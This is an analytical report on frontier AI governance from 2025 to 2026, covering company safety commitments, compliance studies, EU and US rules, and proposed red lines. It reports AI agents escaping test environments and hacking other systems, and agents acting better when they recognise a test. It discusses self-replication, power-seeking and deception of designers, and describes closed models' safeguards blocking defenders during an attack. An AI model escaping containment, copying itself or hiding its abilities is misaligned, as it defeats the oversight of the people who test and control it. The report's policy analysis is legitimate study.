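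These requests would apply to states as well as developers, but neither man asked for a world regulator with power over companies. The Security Council could help with a ban on biological weapons, which nearly all governments already accept in principle. It is less likely to agree on limits for frontier models, because the United States has a veto, and Kratsios told the meeting that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with new global institutions.

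Britain was the most receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were "telling us in stark terms" that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technological cliques and promoted open-source models.

Unlike Altman and Amodei, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the greater risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI. When his staff tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they defended the company with an open model from China.

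Delangue's case shows convincingly that crude safeguards can deprive a victim of a defensive tool during an attack. It is a weaker argument for open models in general, because attackers can download them too. Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But defenders would still depend on the developer's permission, which is what worries Delangue. Pakistan's foreign minister raised a related fear, that safety measures might become "instruments of denial of technology".

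Zuckerberg did not join the call either. Roytburg cites Zuckerberg's interview with NBC News that week as a sign that the American AI industry was not united behind Altman and Amodei.

### Who should enforce a slower pace?

Many critics who take the dangers seriously objected that the companies still had too much influence over the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals favour Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public two months later.

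Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators may not be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Evaluators who sit beside much better paid Anthropic staff, and do similar work, will be tempted to apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's investors pay them equally well, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for a government power to block models and in September for a legal duty to admit evaluators. Until that duty becomes law, however, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

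In a letter to the US Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other campaign groups made a similar demand, asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They wanted compulsory independent audits and opposed any federal law that would cancel stronger state laws. OpenAI had asked for the opposite on state laws in 2025.

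Amodei moved some way towards these critics in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Sacks still called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

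In early December, American legislators were considering three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman had proposed a similar licence in 2023, but in 2025 he called prior approval disastrous.

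## Which rules bound the companies, and did they keep them?

In early 2025 the main limits on frontier developers were the companies' own promises. Most of the largest Western developers published the safety plans they had promised in Seoul, but the plans left them wide discretion. By mid-2026 four of these developers had weakened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous. By then, laws in Europe and California had made some of the other promises legally binding.

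### The Seoul promises and the Paris deadline

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, now usually called Z.ai. The text published by the UK government contains eight undertakings. The most important ones for frontier models are to:

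- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces it, with specific examples;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can do so.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Companies can change their approach if they publicly explain why. They can also withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

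Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Seven more of the original sixteen followed: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, though xAI produced only a draft in time for Paris. METR's list of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes nothing from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four developers that joined the commitments later, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax did not.

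The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group considered every company's risk thresholds vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

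xAI's final version, published in August 2025, was weaker than its draft in one important way. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and the final text removed them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

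The most public dispute over the commitments involved Google. In an August 2025 letter quoted by Fortune (2025), a group of British lawmakers called its delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

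The Seoul text calls for companies to report a model's capabilities and limitations publicly but sets no deadline after release, so Google could argue that a late report still met the commitment. Google's silence about government testing is harder to defend, because the companies had promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

### From threshold to safeguard at Anthropic

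The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, includes a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help someone with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The next step is testing, in which testers have to draw out the model's best performance. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic specified that it would repeat its tests both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power behind a model had grown by a set amount.

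Staff then summarise the results in a capability report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model needs stronger protection, and they share the decision with the board. If they decide it does, Anthropic must apply stricter safeguards called ASL-3, which include measures to block dangerous uses and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic must also explain in a second report why the safeguards are good enough.

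Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company's tests had not shown that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but they could not rule it out. The framework worked much as intended here, since a test result led to burdensome precautions before release.

It also gave the company a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that the policy described the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse mainly as general goals, such as "defense in depth". No outsider had to confirm that the safeguards worked, and the people who decided whether they were adequate ran the company, which wanted to release the model.

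Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and a third major version in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, this third version replaced binding promises with "recommendations for industry-wide safety" that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

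The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy such a model has no exception for the behaviour of competitors, so it is hard to see how a company that might continue anyway is still keeping it. The companies may revise their approach if they give reasons, and Anthropic did so openly, so it can claim to have followed the procedure. A conditional pledge has some logic, since a developer that is careful alone may lose its lead and make the public little safer. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are careless gives the least protection during a race, when the public needs it most.

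### What the compliance studies measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on an older set of eight commitments, made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits its staff's access to model weights. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

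The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had mostly not promised to publish such information and may have security reasons to keep it private. Some of the sixteen also develop few models of their own. The study is stronger evidence that the promises were badly designed. Nobody had to report on progress, so more than a year after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether they had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment.

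Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere got the lowest score, 8%. The median was 18%.

They deliberately chose a demanding standard, and a young industry is unlikely to score well against rules that airlines and reactor operators developed over decades. Their more damaging finding is that a company that adopted the best provision any competitor had written on each point would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by copying one another.

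The frameworks were best at describing how a company decides whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks for this. The frameworks were much weaker on oversight. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and none promised to let outside testers write reports without interference.

These scores measure what the companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. Meta scored 21%, just above Google DeepMind's 20%, because its text made firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third in its own ratings. It disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

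The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of conduct, including whistleblower policies, safety research and harm to users. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

OpenAI received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Its score then fell from 2.31 to 2.28 in a later edition, but such a small change means little, especially since the list of indicators and the panel also changed slightly. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss.

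Mistral objected to the index's method, telling Axios that it penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral also said it was risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

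Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It is right that some tests of a model's built-in safeguards are less informative when customers are expected to add their own, but that doesn't explain the missing framework. A developer of open models can still set out which abilities would be too dangerous to release, and it has more reason to do so because it cannot take the weights back after release.

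The reviewers' opinions affect the grades, but much of the underlying evidence is factual. OpenAI, for example, said in the institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It had already signed a European code that requires such reports.

### Reports to the OECD and pledges in China

The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 but put off monitoring it. In February 2025 it introduced partial monitoring through a reporting scheme run by the OECD. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire on seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. This makes it easier to compare companies, and a false answer could embarrass the company that gave it. But the companies describe their own conduct and can decline to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google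 DeepMind sent substantive reports, according to the Future of Life Institute, while Meta, xAI and Mistral sent none.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to create internal structures for security. DeepSeek had not joined the Seoul commitments, but it was under this voluntary pledge when it released R1 in January 2025.

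The results have been hard to see from outside. By mid-2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published no safety framework. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed their commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Chinese law binds these companies, in some respects more tightly than American federal law. Since 2023 providers of generative AI have had to remove unlawful content, adjust the model that produced it and report the matter to the authorities. But that rule is mainly about controlling information and was not written for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

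### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect. The Act states these duties briefly, and the code explains how to meet them. The code is not legally binding, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act until European technical standards are ready, in August 2027 at the earliest.

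Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Under this chapter, a company must:

- write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI;
- identify and analyse the systemic risks of each model, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation;
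- decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit;
- apply safeguards, and protect the weights from theft;
- report to the AI Office on the model and how the company assessed it;
- make particular people responsible for managing the risks;
- track serious incidents and report them.

A company must send its first report on an incident within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

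Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, and companies still have a large say in how much risk they accept. The main difference is that a regulator receives the documents and can question them. The public may see less. Mistral, for example, signed the code but has not published a framework, though it may have given one to the AI Office.

The Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026 shows how uneven participation was:

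| Company | Published a safety framework | Reported to the OECD scheme | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | No | Refused |
| xAI | Yes | No | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | No | No | Signed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | No | No public position |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No public position |
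| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No public position |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

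Kaplan's complaint is partly fair, because the code is far more detailed than the Act, which allows other ways to comply. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but has to show in its own way that it does. By refusing, Meta avoided the code's specific methods but gave up a fairly predictable way of satisfying the regulator.

### Does European law apply to the whole world?

The AI Act also binds foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so its rules can have effects worldwide, which legal scholars call the "Brussels effect". A developer usually trains one model for all its markets. If it has to test whether that model can help someone make biological weapons, or protect the model's weights better, before selling it in Europe, people elsewhere, such as in Brazil or Kenya, benefit too.

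There is some evidence of this effect. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet California and EU requirements. The Future of Life Institute also noted that five developers, four of them American and one British-based but American-owned, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But the retreat from promises to pause came in the same period, so the deadlines apparently led companies to write more without strengthening their commitments on pausing.

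The effect is weaker for safeguards that a company can switch on by region, such as filters on a chatbot's answers. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. The Act does not cover military uses, and it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The research exemption matters because developers use powerful models internally before releasing them. OpenAI disclosed to the institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". European law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign company that posts its model's weights online and has no staff or assets in the EU.

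Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

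These would be difficult first cases. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption applies because the agents escaped during testing. But the harm reached companies outside the laboratory, and a regulator could reasonably question whether the exemption should cover that. The outcome will show whether the Act can deal with dangers that arise before a product launch.

American states took a narrower approach. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten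 this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All but SpaceX had also made the 2023 promises that Wang and colleagues later studied.

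The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed on one in a meeting with the administration's AI task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

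| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20, from several regions | Six, all American |
| Intolerable risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | No thresholds announced |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | No such promise announced |
| Internal responsibility | Assign roles and enough resources | A safety team by 31 December; control standards in January |
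| Outside checks | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part | An external auditor by 31 December |
| Company boards | Not mentioned | Board reviews in January |
| Publication | A public safety framework by February 2025 | No public report announced |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

The accord is strongest on auditing, the area where Stelling and colleagues found the companies' frameworks weakest. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero for internal audit. A compulsory outside audit would be a real improvement on a promise to explain whether an outside audit takes place. Meta, which refused the European code, has accepted an auditor at the request of its own government.

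But auditors need something to check a company against. In finance, accountants compare a company's books with detailed rules written by others. The six companies have to hire their auditors before the control standards are due. If the standards only require a company to follow its own procedures, an auditor could approve the release of a dangerous model because the required people had signed the forms. The Seoul commitments at least asked companies to say which risks they would never accept.

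The auditors' independence is also uncertain, since the companies will choose them. Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer have not joined the accord. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that misses the December deadline will face no penalty.

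## Where would red lines be drawn?

In Seoul, each company had promised to choose its own limit on severe risks. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to set common limits for every developer by the end of 2026. They called these limits red lines, meaning prohibitions that apply everywhere, whatever the benefits of crossing them, but did not specify where to draw them.

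### The Global Call and its signatories

Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the UN's AI panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded.

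The text has four paragraphs. The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, unemployment and the manipulation of children, and they expect meaningful human control of AI to become harder in the coming years. They want "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing international frameworks and company promises, and an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. That deadline gave governments 15 months. For comparison, UN members had just spent eight months negotiating a scientific panel that cannot make recommendations.

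The first signatories included nine former heads of state or ministers, ten Nobel laureates and 70 organisations. According to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed by July 2026. Several work for frontier developers: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Their signatures do not commit their companies, and none of the roughly 65 individual signatories featured on the website is the chief executive of a frontier developer.

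One frontier developer, Z.ai (Zhipu), signed as an organisation. It still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A press article, *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed, but the campaign's list of organisations includes neither.

### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but its website gives ten examples. It divides them into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave.

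| Kind | Subject | What a red line would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Letting AI make launch or other critical command decisions |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control |
| Use | Surveillance | Mass surveillance and social scoring, which rates citizens by their conduct |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that make users believe they are dealing with a human |
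| Use | Children | Sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Use | Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts |
| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation |
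| Behaviour | Shutdown | Systems that people cannot stop at once after losing control of them |

Some examples could count as either uses or behaviours. A fraudster can tell a chatbot to pose as a bank clerk, which is a use, but a chatbot might also claim to be human without being told to. The cyberattack and weapons examples usually involve a person who wants to do harm. The campaign presumably counts them as behaviours because the developer has to prevent them before the system reaches that person.

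Legislators have long experience of prohibiting uses. They describe an act, and a court decides whether the accused did it. If they prohibit a behaviour instead, the developer must show that the model will not do it, whatever a user types. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains why this is so difficult. Nobody can fully trace why a large language model gives a particular answer. These models also learn by imitating people, who do not behave safely. Attackers search for the rare prompt that gets past the safeguards, so a low average failure rate is little evidence that a model will never produce the prohibited behaviour.

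Terms such as "power-seeking", the article's example, are also harder to define. An AI system that acquires more computing power may be seeking power or just completing its user's task. The article suggests prohibiting any action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but a coding agent might break that rule by installing a useful program.

The article puts the burden of proof on developers and concedes that many of them "probably" cannot meet it with today's language models. It argues that those developers should design safer systems, just as a nuclear plant operator must prove that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor. Applied strictly, this requirement would keep most leading models off the market. Supporters can accept that result if they think the danger is comparable to a nuclear accident, but anyone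 who doubts the danger will see it as a general ban on frontier AI.

### What the scientists' dialogues proposed

Scientists had begun drafting red lines for AI behaviour two years before the Global Call. In October 2023, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. At the first meeting, near Oxford, the participants recommended that any system that crossed a red line should be shut down immediately, "including all copies", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

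IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, written in Beijing in March 2024, proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. The rule against deception protects the others, because testing a system is useless if it can hide what it can do.

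The Beijing group also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed, but nobody from a large American developer did. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Six months later a Chinese safety framework warned of AI copying itself and seeking power, though the officials may not have taken the idea from the scientists.

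IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, asks developers to show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing.

In a joint statement from Shanghai in July 2025, scientists said some current AI systems already had "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* observes that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, took part, and its chief executive signed the statement. The scientists asked for compulsory safety testing and monitoring, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders can verify. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, an international body would coordinate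 the standards. The signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

By 2026 the group's most urgent concern was misuse. At a meeting in London, the scientists predicted that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year and that biological misuse would soon follow, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Governments may find it easier to start with misuse, since few want criminals to have such abilities.

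### Turning one red line into a rule

Self-replication is a good test case for red lines because, according to the OECD article, it is easier to define than power-seeking. Suppose a regulator turned "no AI may copy itself without permission" into the following rule. A developer may release an AI agent only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends with an unauthorised copy. A copy means the agent's weights, or a model of similar ability, running on another computer. It is unauthorised unless both the agent's operator and the computer's owner have agreed to it. A developer whose agent breaks the rule after release must shut down every copy.

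The first difficulty is defining replication. Cloud services routinely copy models, for instance when more customers log on, so the rule has to depend on permission. But an agent can also request a hundred helpers from its developer's servers, which puts many more instances of it to work without the agent copying any weights. The Beijing statement also covers the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which might include a model that writes much of the code for its successor. The rule allows almost anything if a manager's general approval of the project counts as permission, but requiring approval for every step would stop a good deal of ordinary research.

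Evaluators could test whether an agent can copy itself by putting it in a sealed network, with its own weights and some spare computers within reach, and telling it to do so. They would then give it other work to see whether it copies itself unasked. The two results may differ, and the Beijing scientists chose the stricter standard, that no system should be "able to" copy itself. Ability depends partly on how well the developer guards the weights, so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another.

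In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with red lines and earlier warning signs for self-replication and other dangers, and checked 18 leading models against them. But an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and a very capable one may break out of the test environment, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did during British tests in 2026. In August that year Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled hacking tests (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). The actions caused no known harm.

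An agent that carried out a million tasks a day could make almost 100 unauthorised copies daily and still stay within a limit of one in 10,000. If an agent makes no unauthorised copy in *n* independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need 30,000 clean runs to support a limit of one in 10,000, and about three million to support one in a million. Even then, the figure would hold only if the tests resembled real use, and attackers will look for situations that the testers missed.

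The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, at least while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, a user can give the model new tools and order it to copy itself to other computers. The Beijing wording requires "explicit human approval" but does not specify whose, so a criminal could supply it. Requiring the computer owner's consent would fix this, but it would not settle how to divide the blame among the developer who released the model, the user who gave the order and the cloud company that rented out the machines.

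Shutdown, the consequence proposed near Oxford, is hardest to carry out when the breach is unauthorised copying, because nobody knows where the copies are. The threat of shutdown also gives a developer a reason not to look for them, since it could lose its main product. Lighter penalties for companies that report a breach promptly would help, but the rule would then work more like ordinary regulation than an absolute prohibition.

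### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed a line based on a system's capability. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific agreement that this can be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

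Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The number of signatures had reached 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, but it did not call for a halt to any activity.

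According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell said the new statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition. The second goes further, because it would keep a system prohibited if the public did not want it, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

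The statement does not specify who would decide that either condition had been met, or whether the "public" means one country or the whole world. Its red line is also hard to apply in time, because a regulator would have to recognise a superintelligent system during development, before anyone could measure its abilities.

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. It also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of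 advanced AI, and only 5% wanted developers to go as fast as possible.

The 64% includes about 30% of adults who said "never", so only about a third chose the position closest to the statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not pick the fastest option, even though 16% of adults accepted continued development of superhuman AI under current conditions.

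The institute that commissioned the poll was also running the campaign, and respondents read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. The description gave both sides, but it included the claim that many researchers expect the last step to take perhaps months or weeks. Oddly, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, since 73% supported the first and 64% the second. The poll is good evidence that Americans were worried and wanted rules, but weaker evidence that they supported this particular prohibition. It did not measure public opinion in China or any other country.

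### Objections and replies

Critics found the proposals too vague. The campaigners for the Global Call reply that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions together. Tegmark defended the superintelligence statement similarly, pointing out that people could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that a principle can come before a definition, but countries took decades to develop their child labour laws, and the Global Call asked for working rules in 15 months.

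HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French Center for AI Safety, as saying the aim was to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen" instead of reacting to a disaster. Others thought it was too early. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, and called the statement proposing a prohibition on superintelligence a "Stop AI" letter. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, replied that if superintelligence is years away, a prohibition would hardly affect anyone in the meantime. That argument holds only if regulators can tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary one, because otherwise they may restrict both.

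A red line might also constrain only those who choose to follow it. According to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to adopt one. The Global Call's organisers want a treaty, national licensing and an international body to verify compliance. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a poor precedent because the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme.

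Red lines on how models behave can partly constrain criminals, though not governments, because few criminals can train a frontier model themselves. If every developer builds models that refuse to help with a biological weapon, criminals who are willing to break the law will still find it harder to get that help. A single developer can undo much of this protection by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards.

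Ball worried more about the power needed to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which he thought would take a global organisation that nobody could keep in check. One reply was that governments already ban unsafe products without such an organisation. That is true of most products, which cause harm where they are sold. But a superintelligent system built in one country could endanger all the others, so enforcement would probably have to reach further than it does for an unsafe car or drug.

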